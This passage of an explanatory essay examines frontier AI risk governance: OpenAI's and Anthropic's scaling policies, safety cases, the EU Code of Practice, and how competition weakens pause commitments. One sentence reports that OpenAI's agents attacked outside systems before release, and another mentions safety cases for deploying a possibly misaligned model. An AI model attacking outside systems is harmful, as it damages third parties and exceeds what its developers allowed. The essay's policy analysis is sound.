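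In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main policy, the highest level of hacking ability is called Critical. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in 2026 without waiting for proof that Astra had reached this level, and without publishing a probability of harm. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California law and European rules. OpenAI (2026) said then that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

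Anthropic's policy used to include a limit closer to HSE's unacceptable region. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a company that stopped alone might fall behind and leave the world less safe. Anthropic also turned some former requirements, such as a high standard of protection against model theft, into recommendations for the whole industry.

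The new version did not lower any existing safeguards and added Risk Reports, which assess the company's overall risk. The person who led the rewrite gave another reason for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which was that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. That is a fair criticism of fixed rules in a fast-changing field, but a company could correct such rules without giving up the pledge to pause.

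Companies also largely judge their own compliance. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, describes internal councils and board committees that review the most serious decisions at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports.

### Safety cases and the European code

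In September 2026 OpenAI called for developers to produce safety cases before frontier training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended them for AI. Producing them before training is sensible, because OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems before any release, so a safety case written for deployment would have come too late.

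A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, as strong versions of the Precautionary Principle do. But the developer only has to show that the risk is acceptable, so the method can still take costs and benefits into account. It also lets engineers argue from how a system works, as Sandia's engineers did with weak links. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that others have outlined a safety case for deploying a powerful AI model that may be misaligned, but that nobody has demonstrated one.

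Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to specifying their criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to develop, sell or use a model, according to the text in *AI Act Documents*. CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, explains that the criteria must be measurable, based on capabilities and set in advance, but that each company chooses how much risk to accept. A company can therefore choose a loose standard at the start, although the code can stop it from loosening that standard just before a release.

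### How competition changes the rules

Anthropic's argument about competitors is a form of expected-loss reasoning. Suppose a careful company's next model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the company pauses, a rival may take its place with a model that has a 3% chance. Pausing reduces the risk only if the chance of the rival stepping in is below one-third. A company that had promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did would have to do so even when this increased the risk.

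The argument's weakness is that every company can use it. If each company expects the other to continue and both release their models, the total risk is about 4%, which a joint pause would have avoided. Each company also has a financial reason to think its rivals are reckless. Koessler and colleagues identify the same problem in limits that count only the danger a model adds beyond that of the models competitors will release anyway, because each company could then justify reckless behavior by saying the others will be reckless too.

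HSE avoids much of this problem by applying the same criteria to every operator it regulates, so an operator that obeys them does not lose business to a British rival that is free to ignore them. Anthropic cannot impose its rules on other developers, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Russell has urged governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence, according to NDTV. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set them. A national limit would not bind foreign competitors, so governments would need to agree on a shared limit. A capability threshold would be easier to enforce jointly than a limit on the probability of catastrophe, because inspectors from different countries could run the same tests on a model even if they disagreed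 about how likely it was to cause one.
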